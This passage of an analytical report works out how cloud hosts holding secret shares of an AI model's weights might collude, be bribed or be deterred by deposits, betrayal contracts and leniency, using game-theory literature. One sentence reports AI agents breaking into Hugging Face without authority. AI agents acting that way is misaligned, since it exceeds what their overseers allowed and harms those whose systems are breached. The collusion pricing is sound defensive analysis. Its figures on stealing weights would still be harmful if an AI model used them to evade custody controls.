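But A has a complete model and can sell C a copy without asking B. If C pays $1.5 billion, A ends up with $3.3 billion and C with $0.3 billion, so both gain, while B loses $1.2 billion. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses this problem in a general model where one party trades with several others whose trades affect one another. In one of its examples, with the quantities scaled up here, a manufacturer supplies two competing firms. All three together would earn the most if each firm bought 100 units. But once the first firm has bought its 100, the manufacturer and the second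 firm do best by trading 150, because the first firm bears part of the loss from the lower price. A seller that can't publicly commit to a limit therefore sells too much, and buyers who expect this pay less from the start. Colluding hosts would have the same difficulty committing to make no more copies.

Colluders may still benefit from paying a host that has no use for the model. Suppose C has noticed suspicious traffic between A and B, and could raise their exposure probability from 5% to 10% by talking. At 10%, each colluder's expected loss would be $2.9 billion, nearly all of its $3 billion gain. C's silence would save A and B a combined $2.9 billion in expected losses. If a host caught taking hush money loses as much as a thief, $29 billion, C would want at least 5% of that, or $1.45 billion. Any payment between $1.45 billion and $2.9 billion leaves all three better off, and at $2 billion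 each has an expected net gain of $0.55 billion. However, C could demand more money later, and the payment would be evidence.

### Selling to an outside buyer

Now suppose the hosts have no use for the model, but a buyer would pay up to $6 billion for it. With p = 5%, a host that sells its share expects to lose $1.45 billion, so it won't sell for less.

In 2-of-3 sharing, the shares are substitutes, because the buyer needs only two of them. If A and B ask for $3 billion each, C can offer its share for $2.5 billion. The host that C displaces can then ask for less, and the undercutting continues until the price per share is close to $1.45 billion. The buyer pays about $2.9 billion for two shares and keeps a surplus of $3.1 billion. Adding the buyer to the game also gives the game a core. The core contains only one division, in which the buyer gets the whole surplus, because the buyer would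 replace any host that asked for part of it with the third host.

In 3-of-3 sharing, the shares are complements because each is useless to the buyer without the others. The three hosts need at least $4.35 billion in total, which leaves $1.65 billion to bargain over. Each host knows that the sale will fail without it and can hold out for more. If each asks for $2.2 billion, the total is $6.6 billion and the buyer refuses, although all four parties could have profited at a lower price.

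Hold-outs are less of a problem for a buyer that can commit to a final offer. In Segal's basic model, the principal makes public, binding offers, and an agent accepts if doing so leaves it at least as well off as being the only one to refuse. The principal may therefore do best by changing what happens after a refusal. In a company takeover, for instance, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed anyway may refuse to sell, hoping to profit as the new owner improves the company. A bid that is valid only if every shareholder accepts removes this hope, because any refusal would stop the takeover.

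A buyer could do the same in 3-of-3 sharing by offering each host slightly more than $1.45 billion, on condition that all three accept. No host could gain by refusing, so its veto would earn it almost nothing. But Segal's principal can commit to an offer, whereas a host might refuse a buyer's "final" offer and expect a better one later. Segal also shows that such all-or-nothing offers work badly with many agents if each has a small chance of failing to respond. If that chance were 5%, an offer needing all three hosts would succeed 86% of the time, and one needing 31 hosts only 20% of the time.

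*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) also examines principals who can't steer agents towards their own preferred outcome or offer different agents different terms. A thief that has to approach each host in secret might have trouble steering the hosts, though secrecy would make it easier to offer them different prices.

Competition between buyers could raise the price. Segal's applications include selling a patent or a nuclear weapon to one of several rivals, each of whom cares who gets it. Suppose a copy of the weights would add $2 billion to an AI developer's profits, and the developer would lose $1 billion if a competitor bought the copy instead. The developer would pay up to $3 billion if it were sure of getting the only copy, but it couldn't be sure, so it would pay less.

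### Bribes that pay only for a decisive vote

A buyer might not have to cover the hosts' losses. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green area that a builder wants to buy cheaply. Each neighbour would lose, say, $10,000 if the sale went ahead, and two votes are enough to approve it. The builder promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

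If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns a penny. If the other two split, a yes vote decides the outcome, and the builder covers that neighbour's loss. Each neighbour therefore always does better by voting yes. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the builder pays three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. The method works for a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the builder has to compensate everyone.

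Sharing the weights with k below n resembles a vote without unanimity, but a host's losses differ from a neighbour's. The neighbours lose the green area however they vote, whereas a host that refuses to sell its share avoids most of the harm. Dal Bó covers this case too, by adding a personal cost of voting yes, such as the anger of a politician's constituents. Let h be the harm that every voter suffers from the decision, and c the personal cost of a yes vote. With three voters, the briber pays the smaller of

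2(h + c) and 3c

The first amount fully compensates two voters. The second covers the personal cost of all three, and the promise about decisive votes covers the rest.

Suppose the developer would drop all three hosts if it discovered a theft. At p = 5%, each host then risks h = $0.45 billion of future hosting profit whether or not it sells. Only the sellers risk L, so c = $1 billion. The buyer can pay $2.9 billion to two hosts or $3 billion to three, so paying all three saves nothing. With L = $5 billion, c falls to $0.25 billion, and the buyer can pay $1.4 billion to two hosts or $0.75 billion to three, so paying all three nearly halves the price. If the developer dropped only the guilty hosts, an honest host would risk nothing, so h would be zero and the buyer would have to pay $1.4 billion. Dropping all the hosts can therefore make collusion cheaper.

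The trick also requires the hosts to trust the buyer. Dal Bó (2007) calls the briber's ability to reward decisive votes differently a key condition. A buyer of weights knows which hosts have sold, but the hosts don't. The buyer could avoid the large payment by falsely claiming that a third host had also sold, and the hosts could neither check the claim nor sue. Without a promise to reward decisive votes differently, Dal Bó's briber has to compensate two of the three voters in full. In elections, secret ballots prevent these bribes by stopping the briber from checking individual votes. Secrecy can't protect shares in the same way, because a host proves that it has sold by handing over its share.

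Voters can also protect themselves by agreeing in advance that anyone who votes yes must pay the others. According to Dal Bó, such contracts can raise the price of a bribe as high as the briber's entire gain. A developer could write a similar clause into its hosting contracts, requiring any host that sold its share to pay the honest ones. Enforcing the clause would still require proof of which host had sold.

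### Using deposits to price collusion

In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019) calculate the cost of colluding and the cost of stopping a service. In their scheme, each participant deposits D with a program on a blockchain. If someone proves that k participants have misused their shares, the program takes everyone's deposit and pays (k − 1)D to whoever reported it. A participant that holds one share and reports the collusion also loses its own deposit, so its net gain is (k − 2)D.

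Let R be the total value that colluders could capture. The central result applies if

R < (k − 2)D / 2

Two companies can then profit from colluding only if each has invested at least kD/2, the price of half the shares they need. A company that has invested less would gain more by taking the reward, and its partner, knowing this, would refuse to collude. The condition also accounts for side payments to keep a partner quiet.

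In an example from Yakira and colleagues, a lottery takes in 1 million in ticket sales, and 250 participants jointly generate the random number that picks the winner. Any 226 of them could generate the number before sales close and buy the winning ticket. If each participant deposits 10,000, collusion doesn't pay unless a company controls at least 113 of them, which would require 1.13 million in deposits. Any 25 participants could stop the draw by refusing to cooperate, but they would lose 250,000 between them.

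The scheme works much worse for three hosts. With k = 2, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so no deposit is large enough. A host that reported its partner would get back only the deposit it lost. With 3-of-3 sharing and R = $6 billion, each host would have to deposit more than $12 billion, which is hard to imagine for a contract that earns it $1 billion a year. A developer with so few hosts would need a different reward rule.

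### Choosing k and n

The table shows what a buyer would have to pay at p = 5% if each host sold for $1.45 billion. The last column assumes that any k hosts can keep the service running.

| Sharing | Lowest price of the model | Coalitions of exactly k hosts | Refusals that stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | $2.9 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | $4.35 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | $4.35 billion | 10 | 3 |
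| 5-of-5 | $7.25 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | $7.25 billion | 21 | 3 |

A buyer that values the model at $6 billion would give up once k reached 5. When the hosts are alike, the lowest price depends on k, not n. But spare hosts push the actual price down towards that minimum and let the buyer choose the cheapest sellers. If one of three hosts were a company worth $4 billion, its expected loss at p = 5% would be at most $0.2 billion. The buyer would then need $1.65 billion for two shares in 2-of-3 sharing, compared with $3.1 billion for all three in 3-of-3. Adding small hosts without raising k can therefore make the model easier to steal.

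Setting k equal to n lets any host stop the service by refusing to cooperate or going offline. A host could use this power to demand higher fees. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, so a week without service could cost a developer of that size $1.3 billion if all its models ran on these hosts. But the developer still has the original weights and can give new shares to a replacement host, so the threat lasts only until the replacement is ready.

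Some protocols let a single host stop the service even when k is low. In the fast three-host method, only host C has both piece 1 and piece 3, so the service stops if C refuses to compute the product x₁y₃. Two hosts are still enough to steal the model. A developer that used this method would get faster computation, but it would have the main drawback of 3-of-3 sharing without the protection against theft by two hosts.

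Raising k also does less to deter hosts that want the model for themselves than hosts that plan to sell it. An outside buyer has a fixed sum to divide among the sellers, so each extra seller makes the deal harder to afford. But if five hosts each got a copy worth $3 billion for uses that didn't overlap, together they would gain $15 billion and expect to lose only $7.25 billion. Collusion would stop paying only when p reached 3/29, the same threshold as for two hosts.

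## Hosts that are compromised, principled or self-interested

A buyer can bribe a host that weighs gains against losses, but some hosts might refuse any price. If the buyer has hacked a host, it already has that host's share and doesn't need to pay for it. The developer therefore has to consider how many shares each kind of host holds, as well as what a share would cost.

### The BAR model

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides the members of a shared computer system into three classes, Byzantine, altruistic and rational, whose initials give the BAR model its name. A Byzantine member may do anything, because it is broken, has been hacked, or wants something the designers didn't foresee, such as harm to the others. An altruistic member follows the protocol exactly, even when it would gain by breaking it. A rational member, whose values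 the designers know, breaks the protocol if and only if it gains by doing so.

Earlier methods each handled only one kind of misbehaviour. Methods for Byzantine faults work only if the number of misbehaving members stays within a limit, which is unrealistic if every member would gain from a little selfishness. Methods for selfish members can fail if even one member is broken and acts against its own interest.

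Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service, BAR-B, for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory. Each member encrypts its files, cuts them into pieces and stores the pieces on other members' disks. In return, it offers an equal amount of space on its own disk. A selfish member would like to use the others' disks but delete the pieces they stored on its own.

BAR-B makes it unprofitable for a member to accept a piece of data and then fail to return it. A member that accepts a piece signs a receipt. If it later returns the wrong data, the receipt and its signed reply prove that it cheated, and the other members expel it. Silence is harder to prove, because the member could claim that the request never arrived. An unanswered request is therefore sent through the whole group, which records whether the member answers. Members also ignore anyone who hasn't sent them a required message, and they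 must audit one another regularly. Reporting a timeout as an excuse doesn't reduce the amount a member has to send, because the report is as long as the longest message it could replace.

The BAR-B service tolerates at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members and treats all the others as rational, so it doesn't depend on altruism. Five members can include one Byzantine member, and eight can include two. Members take turns proposing the next command, and a slow proposer has an interest in stalling until the others accept its proposal. BAR-B therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that complete its turn, which is why it needs one more member than standard Byzantine protocols.

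These incentives work only on members that act alone. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members don't collude, and they count any that do as Byzantine. For an AI developer, this assumption leaves out the main problem. If two of five cloud companies pooled their shares, they would count as two Byzantine members, one more than the limit.

The limit also protects members' ability to recover their files, rather than the files' secrecy, since members encrypt them before handing them over. A developer could use similar receipts and audits to make hosts do their part of the computing. But these would not expose passive pooling, because the hosts would sign no contradictory messages.

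### Coalitions and arbitrary behaviour together

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines a standard, (k,t)-robustness, that allows for collusion among rational parties. Because k already means the number of shares needed to rebuild the model, this report uses r for the size of the rational coalition and b for the number of parties that may do anything.

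A plan is r-resilient if no coalition of up to r parties can make any of its members better off by deviating. It is b-immune if nothing that up to b parties do can make any of the others worse off. An (r, b)-robust plan stays r-resilient whatever up to b parties do. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) makes the definition of robustness stricter by also requiring immunity and by letting the b parties help the coalition.

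The 2006 paper gives practical reasons for ruling out a gain for any member of a coalition, even if the others would lose by joining. One member may have hijacked the others' machines, may be threatening them, or may gain enough to pay them for their help.

Suppose five hosts hold shares in 3-of-5 sharing and plan to refuse any offer to pool them. As in the running example, the model is worth $6 billion to the colluders, and each of them would lose $29 billion if exposed. At p = 5%, three rational hosts that pooled their shares would each gain $2 billion and expect to lose $1.45 billion. The plan is therefore 2-resilient but not 3-resilient. If a Byzantine host gave its share away, two rational hosts could use it to rebuild the model, and each would gain $3 billion for the same expected loss, so the plan is (2, 0)-robust but not (2, 1)-robust.

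The developer's contracts partly determine whether the plan is immune. If the developer dropped all five hosts whenever one share leaked, a single Byzantine host could cost each of the others $9 billion in future profit by publishing its own share.

Both papers are about when a group can do without a trusted mediator. Everyone would send the mediator their private information, and it would tell each party what to do. For the hosts, the mediator would be a machine that everyone trusted with the complete model, and computing on shares would replace it. The table gives the conditions from the 2007 paper and the smallest group that satisfies each one when two rational parties may collude and one party is Byzantine.

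| Number of parties | What else they need | Smallest n for r = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3(r + b) | Nothing, and they needn't know one another's payoffs | 10 |
| n > 2r + 3b | Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | 8 |
| n > 2(r + b) | A broadcast channel, and tolerance for a small error | 7 |
| n > r + 3b | Cryptography, and tolerance for a small error | 6 |
| n > r + b | Cryptography, a trusted list of everyone's public keys, and tolerance for a small error | 4 |

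A small error means that a party could gain slightly by deviating. A punishment is an action by the other parties that leaves every deviator worse off than if it had complied, such as ending the exchange in rational secret sharing. Abraham and colleagues also prove that the first four conditions can't be relaxed in general, because for any smaller group with the same resources, the replacement fails in at least one game. The results assume that messages arrive in fixed rounds, and *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) repeats this limit when it restates the n > 3(r + b) condition.

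Five hosts, of which two might collude and one is Byzantine, satisfy only the last condition. The developer could supply the list of keys, so five hosts might be enough to replace the trusted machine. But the results cover tasks in which every party is supposed to learn the outcome, whereas hosts should never learn the weights. The punishment also stops working once a coalition has pooled k shares, because it then has the model whatever the other hosts do.

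One part of the analysis applies directly to custody. When Abraham and colleagues add b arbitrary parties to secret sharing, they replace the condition r < k with b + r < k, because the arbitrary parties might send their shares to the coalition.

### When no party is honest

*Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation* (Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, also 2006) studies groups in which every party is either rational or controlled by one adversary. Its protocol sets k at half of n, rounded up, and lets the adversary control up to k − 2 parties. With five parties, k is 3 and the adversary may control one. If the adversary controlled k − 1 parties, it could give their shares to one rational party, which would then have k shares and no reason to continue. The limit of k − 2 is the condition b + r < k with r = 1.

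Like Gordon and Katz's method, the protocol mixes real and fake rounds, here with an even chance of each. Every party proves cryptographically that its share is genuine. Because more than k parties are rational, a party that withholds its share can't stop the others from learning the result. The designers therefore don't need to know how much a party values being the only one to learn it.

The protocol also discourages rational parties from making side deals. A party that receives any message outside the protocol stops cooperating for good, unless it knows the message came from the adversary. One malicious party can therefore stop the whole computation, as Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos acknowledge, and for a hosted model that would be an outage.

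The rule deters only parties that still need the others' help. In 3-of-5 sharing, two rational hosts and a hacked one together already have enough shares. The game's payoffs also don't depend on whether the adversary learns the result, because the adversary is assumed not to care. But an adversary obtaining a frontier model's weights is one of the outcomes the developer most wants to prevent.

### Counting the shares

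Suppose b of the hosts holding shares are Byzantine, r are rational and the rest are altruistic. Byzantine hosts might give their shares to anyone, rational hosts might sell theirs, and altruistic hosts keep theirs.

| Shares | Result |
|---|---|
| b + r is below k | The weights are safe whatever the incentives |
| b is below k, but b + r is at least k | Incentives decide, and at least k − b rational hosts would have to join |
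| b is at least k | The weights are lost whatever the incentives |

With one Byzantine host, two rational hosts and two altruistic hosts, b + r = 3. In 3-of-5 sharing, the Byzantine host and both rational hosts could together rebuild the model, so its safety depends on whether the rational hosts would agree to collude. In 4-of-5 sharing, the same three hosts would be one share short, so bribing the rational hosts would not help.

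When the outcome depends on incentives, each Byzantine host makes collusion more attractive to rational hosts by contributing its share of the weights without taking payment. The table applies the running example to 3-of-5 sharing and assumes that the rational colluders divide the full $6 billion.

| Byzantine hosts | Rational hosts needed | Gain to each | Lowest p that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
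| 0 | 3 | $2 billion | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2 | $3 billion | 10.3% |
| 2 | 1 | $6 billion | 20.7% |
| 3 | 0 | None | No p is enough |

With two Byzantine hosts, one company can decide alone, without having to trust a partner or divide the gain. An outside buyer would also pay less if it had already hacked a host. At p = 5%, it would have to pay three rational hosts at least $4.35 billion, but only $2.9 billion for two if it had hacked the third.

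A Byzantine partner is also dangerous to the colluders, because it might send a false share, publish the model or report them. Some schemes that reward reporting work even when malicious hosts take part. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members expect the worst from Byzantine ones. A host that made the same assumption would probably refuse to collude, but a developer can't count on a company being that cautious when it stands to gain $3 billion.

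Raising k makes the service easier to stop. If the Byzantine hosts refuse to work, the other n − b hosts must be able to run the model without them, so k can be at most n − b. Combining this with the secrecy condition gives

b + r < k ≤ n − b

No k satisfies both conditions unless the altruistic hosts outnumber the Byzantine ones. In the example, k has to be 4. If the Byzantine host goes offline, any one of the other four can stop the service.

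A host may also send a wrong number. With five shares and k = 3, the error correction that Abraham and colleagues use can still recover the right result if one host does this. With k = 4, it can only detect the error, and identifying the host that sent the wrong number would require cryptographic proofs.

The rule also assumes that altruistic hosts ignore shares they shouldn't have. *MPC with Friends and Foes*, by Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, points out that the usual definitions of security don't count it as a breach of privacy if honest parties learn one another's secrets. In 2-of-3 sharing, a Byzantine host could send its share unasked to an altruistic one, which could then rebuild the model. Even if the altruistic host chose not to, anyone who broke into it before it deleted the extra share could rebuild the model. The developer can prevent this by keeping b + 1 below k, as Lysyanskaya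 and Triandopoulos do for a different reason.

### Who could count as altruistic

Universities, public bodies and non-profit organisations are the obvious candidates, because they don't exist to make money for shareholders. A developer that relied on a few of them would be assuming something similar to the two-tier model of Garay, Gelles and colleagues, which guarantees that a small subset of servers is honest at the beginning. No one can guarantee that a real institution is honest, and its leaders and funding can change.

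Unselfish behaviour does occur in computer networks. Abraham and colleagues cite research on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, in which almost 70% of users shared nothing and the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. But willingness to share music is poor evidence of willingness to guard a secret. The altruists in the 2006 paper are parties who would prefer more people to learn the secret. A university laboratory that believed in open science might publish the weights on principle. It would be Byzantine under the definitions of Aiyer and colleagues, even if its motives were good.

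A host's label can also be misleading if the host depends on others in practice. Hosts that compute on shares need a lot of hardware, which a university might rent from a cloud company. If that company was also a host, it could read both its own share and the university's. The developer therefore has to count shares by who controls the machines. A public body has a similar weakness if a minister can order it to hand over its share.

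An institution thought to be principled might sell its share cheaply if it proved willing to sell, since a non-profit with $100 million in assets has an expected loss of at most $5 million at p = 5%. In the 4-of-5 arrangement, misjudging one such institution would raise b + r to 4. A buyer with access to the Byzantine host's share could then get the model for about $2.9 billion, whereas before, no price would have been enough.

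Adding altruistic hosts would leave room for error. With one Byzantine host, two rational hosts and four believed to be altruistic, 5-of-7 sharing would keep the weights safe even if one of the four was really rational or Byzantine. But the developer would need to find four trustworthy institutions that could do the computing, and a larger group would probably make the model slower.

### How a host can turn Byzantine

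A host's class can change after the developer has chosen that host. Intruders might take over its systems, a government might force it to hand over its share, or AI agents might act without authority, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A company can be rational as a whole while an employee sells its share against its interests.

How many hosts turn Byzantine together depends on what they have in common. If each of five hosts had an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that three or more were compromised in the same year would be about 0.1%. But if all five ran the same software, one flaw could expose them all. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw would be more than eight times as large, and raising k to 4 or 5 would not reduce it. Hosts that run different software avoid this risk, but they would still need to be in different countries,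 because a government that could compel three of the five would have enough shares to reconstruct the weights under 3-of-5 sharing without paying anyone.

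## Contracts that pay a cloud provider to betray a collusion

A developer can try to set rational hosts against each other by rewarding the one that betrays a collusion. The deposit scheme of Yakira and colleagues does this for large groups, but it can't deter a pair. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed contracts for exactly two cloud companies. (They are not the team behind PUMA.)

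Dong and colleagues consider a client who wants the answer to a long computation and can't check it alone, so the client gives the same job to two clouds and compares the results. A cloud could save money by making up an answer, but two made-up answers would differ unless the clouds agreed on one. A third cloud would make such an agreement harder, but paying three clouds would usually wipe out the saving from renting, which they estimated at 50–69% of the cost of a company's own machines. The client could instead ask for a cryptographic proof that the answer is correct, but that typically costs at least a thousand times as much as the computation itself.

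The agreements are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold the parties' money and pay it out by fixed rules. Colluders can use them too, because the rules apply even to an agreement that no court would enforce.

### The Prisoner's contract

The client offers each cloud a payment, and each cloud puts up a deposit. If the answers match, the client pays both clouds and returns their deposits. If they don't, a trusted arbiter repeats the computation for a fee, and any cloud that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit. If only one cloud was wrong, the other receives its payment, its own deposit and what remains of the cheater's deposit after the arbiter's fee.

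The dollar amounts below are illustrative. The arbiter has to cost more than the two clouds together, or the client would hire the arbiter instead.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | client's payment to each cloud | $100 |
| c | a cloud's cost of doing the computation | $60 |
| f | arbiter's fee | $250 |
| D | each cloud's deposit with the client | $400 |
| B | bribe from one cloud to the other | $20 |
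| S | stake that each colluder puts up | $600 |

Neither cloud sees the other's answer before it sends its own. The table lists cloud 1's profit first.

| | Cloud 2 computes | Cloud 2 sends the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud 1 computes | $40, $40 | $190, −$400 |
| Cloud 1 sends the agreed false answer | −$400, $190 | $100, $100 |

If cloud 2 computes, cloud 1 earns $40 by computing and loses $400 by cheating. If cloud 2 sends the false answer, cloud 1 earns $100 by going along with it and $190 by betraying it. Computing is better either way, so both clouds compute and earn $40, although each would have earned $100 from a successful collusion. Betrayal pays if

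w − c + D − f > w, or D > c + f

In the example, D must exceed $310. Dong and colleagues prove that under this condition, honest computing is the only sequential equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium is a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium, in which each choice must also be the party's best one when it makes it, given its beliefs about earlier moves.

Since f is more than 2w, each cloud must deposit more than twice what it is paid for the job. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud with many clients would need a large cash reserve.

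### The Colluder's contract

The clouds can escape this dilemma with a secret contract of their own. The cloud that starts the collusion (the ringleader) promises the other (the follower) a bribe B, and each puts up a stake S. If both send the agreed false answer, the follower gets the bribe and both get their stakes back. If only one sends it, that cloud takes the other's stake.

With both contracts in force, the profits are as follows, with the ringleader's first.

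| | Follower computes | Follower sends the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ringleader computes | $40, $40 | −$430, $220 |
| Ringleader sends the false answer | $200, −$410 | $80, $120 |

The follower now does better by sending the false answer whatever the ringleader does. The ringleader can expect this, and prefers earning $80 to losing $430. Collusion is the only equilibrium if the Prisoner's contract still has D > c + f and

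B < c and S > (w − c + D − f) + D − B

The first inequality ensures that the ringleader is better off than with honest work. The second requires a stake of more than $570. A smaller stake would also help the colluders if it were above $90, because betrayal would then be unprofitable for both of them, though honest computing may remain a second equilibrium.

### The Traitor's contract

The client could respond with a bigger bonus for honesty, but the clouds could then raise their stakes, and each side could keep outbidding the other indefinitely. The Traitor's contract avoids this escalation by letting a cloud keep its promise to the colluders while reporting them.

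1. The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract and paid in its money.
2. The follower reports the collusion. The client signs a Traitor's contract with the first cloud to report, and only with that one. The reporter puts up the arbiter's fee, $250, and the client puts up w + 2D − f, or $650.
3. The follower signs the Colluder's contract and sends the agreed false answer, which earns it the bribe and saves its stake. It also does the computation and gives the client the correct answer under the Traitor's contract.
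4. The client calls the arbiter, who finds that both official answers are wrong. Both clouds lose their deposits, and the reporter receives the $650 and its $250 back.

| Follower's choice | Ringleader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to collude | $40 | $40 |
| Collude and stay silent | $80 | $120 |
| Collude and report | −$420 | $210 |

Reporting earns the follower D − c − f = $90 more than silence, so reporting again pays when D > c + f. A ringleader that can work this out never offers the bribe, and both clouds compute honestly. A cloud that falsely reports a collusion loses the $250, because the arbiter finds that nobody cheated.

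The cheaters' deposits cover most of the reward. The client collects $800 in lost deposits and pays $250 to the arbiter and $650 to the reporter. It gets a correct answer for $100, the price of one honest cloud.

Dong and colleagues ran all three contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A Prisoner's contract cost $0.65 in fees without a dispute and $0.88 with one, a Colluder's contract cost $0.42, and a Traitor's contract cost $0.53. Most of this was the cost of storing the program, and resetting a used Prisoner's contract cost about a cent. They calculated these figures with one ether at $87 and low network fees, so the same contracts could cost far more at other times. The figures also exclude the cost of the arbiter and the money tied up in deposits.

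### Why pooled shares are harder to report

Dong and colleagues consider only whether answers are correct, not whether data stay secret. Their arbiter can settle any dispute by repeating the computation. But passive pooling leaves every answer correct, so both hosts would get their deposits back under this check, and the traitor therefore has to bring evidence of the pooling.

A partner's share seems like good evidence, because the traitor isn't supposed to have it. In the earlier example of splitting the number 17, host A lacks the piece 52. If A produces it, the developer knows that somebody leaked it, but B and C both hold that piece. With Shamir's method, each host has a different share, so the developer can match a leaked share to its owner. The owner could still claim that A stole it by hacking. Cryptographic proofs that someone has rebuilt a secret may help, but they don't show who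 took part.

This evidence also comes late, because in 2-of-3 sharing a host that can produce its partner's share already has enough to rebuild the model. In the Traitor's contract, by contrast, the false answer does no harm because the client also gets the correct one. The developer could reward hosts for reporting an invitation before any shares change hands, but the reporter might then have only a few messages, or its own account of a conversation, as evidence.

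Weak evidence makes false accusations harder to deter. Suppose the reward is $1.55 billion, and a host with an invented story has a 5% chance of convincing the judge. Its expected reward is about $78 million, so deterring it would require putting a deposit of at least $82 million at risk. An honest host with a 50% chance of proving a real invitation would still report it at any deposit below $1.55 billion. A wide range of deposits would therefore deter the false report without discouraging the honest one, but only if judges can tell good evidence from bad that well.

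The lack of a visible trace is also a problem for the colluders. A Colluder's contract reads the clouds' answers from the blockchain and pays out based on them, but a simple program of this kind can't verify whether one host has privately given another a genuine share.

### The reward in the running example

In the running example, two hosts have pooled their shares and each expects to gain G − p(L + V), which is $1.55 billion at p = 5%. A host that reports the theft, surrenders its copy and receives full immunity gives up this amount, so the reward has to be at least as large.

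Full immunity is hard to promise. The developer can drop its own claims and keep the reporter as a host, but it can't bind prosecutors or stop other customers from leaving. The table includes a case in which the reporter still loses $5 billion.

| Exposure probability (p) | Reward needed with full immunity | Reward needed if the reporter still loses $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 billion | $8.00 billion |
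| 5% | $1.55 billion | $6.55 billion |
| 10% | $0.10 billion | $5.10 billion |

With full immunity, the partner's deposit could pay for the reward. A deposit of about $1.55 billion from each host would be enough at p = 5%, far less than the $12 billion that Yakira and colleagues' rule would require in 3-of-3 sharing. But $1.55 billion is still more than a host earns from the contract in a year.

These rewards assume that the traitor surrenders its copy, which nobody can verify. If it secretly keeps a copy worth $3 billion, it needs no reward to report the theft, because full immunity already removes an expected loss of $1.45 billion. The developer then learns of the theft and can punish the other host, but the traitor still has the model.

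The contract therefore protects the weights only if the fear of betrayal stops hosts from pooling their shares in the first place. A small risk of betrayal is enough. At p = 5%, a host is deterred if it also sees a 5.6% chance that its partner will report it, which brings the total chance of exposure to 10.3%. If L were only $5 billion, the chance of betrayal would have to be about 17% to deter it.

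### What leniency has done to cartels

Competition authorities have used a similar offer for decades. A company that fixed prices with its competitors can escape government penalties if it is the first to confess and cooperates fully. The United States introduced its current policy for companies in 1993, and the European Union and many other jurisdictions followed.

Nobody can count undetected cartels, so it is hard to tell how many cartels leniency prevents. Researchers look at how the number of discovered cartels changes over time. If leniency helps authorities find cartels, discoveries should rise soon after it begins. If it also deters companies from forming them, discoveries should later fall below their old level. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models this process and tests the model on all US cartel charges over 20 years. The results were consistent with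 both better detection and stronger deterrence.

Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced leniency in 1996. Among more than 500 cartels that the US prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer new ones. CPI's *Letter from the Editor* (2019) described a debate over a perceived decline in leniency applications, which could mean that there were fewer cartels or that their members had become less willing to confess.

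An estimated 80–90% of US applications came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Passive pooling by hosts might never give anyone a reason to investigate. If colluders confess mainly when they expect to be caught, a promise of immunity will achieve little while p is close to zero.

Ordinary leniency only reduces a penalty, whereas the Traitor's contract pays a reward. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) compared the two in a laboratory experiment. Students played in pairs as competing companies, each choosing a price from 0 to 12 in every round. Each earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But if one player cut the price to 7 while the other stayed at 9, the first earned 296 and the second earned 20.

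The two players could discuss prices before choosing them, and doing so counted as forming a cartel. Each subject played under only one of four sets of rules.

| Rules | What happened to cartels | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | Baseline | Baseline |
| Fines | Fewer formed | Higher on average than with no penalties |
| Fines, with leniency for the first to report | Fewer still, but the survivors were more stable | Lower than with fines alone, but not lower than with no penalties |
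| Fines, with a reward for reporting | Some still formed, but players systematically reported them | Fell to the competitive level |

Players could report a cartel before their partner saw their prices, so they could undercut the partner and report the cartel in the same round. Bigoni and colleagues think that under fines alone, the threat of a report helped deter cartel members from cheating. With leniency, players almost never formed a cartel again after one of them had cheated and reported it.

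These results favour rewards over immunity alone, but an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found no extra deterrence from rewards. It used groups of three that played only once, while the later subjects had many rounds to learn. Both sets of players risked far less than a cloud company would.

### Collusions staged for the reward

When Bigoni and colleagues offered rewards, the cartels that still formed were mainly attempts to collect the money at the partner's expense. This does little harm in a market, because prices fall once a player betrays the cartel. If hosts did the same with their shares of a model's weights, each attempt could create another complete copy of the model.

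Suppose host A invites B to pool shares, intending to report the collusion. If A reports first, it gets full immunity and a reward R. If B reports first, A loses L + V = $29 billion. If A surrenders its copy, it expects to profit when the probability that B reports first is below R / (R + 29), with R in billions of dollars. If A secretly keeps a copy worth $3 billion, this limit rises to (R + 3) / (R + 29).

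| Reward | Limit if A surrenders its copy | Limit if A keeps a copy |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 1.7% | 11.9% |
| $1.55 billion | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| $3 billion | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| $8 billion | 21.6% | 29.7% |

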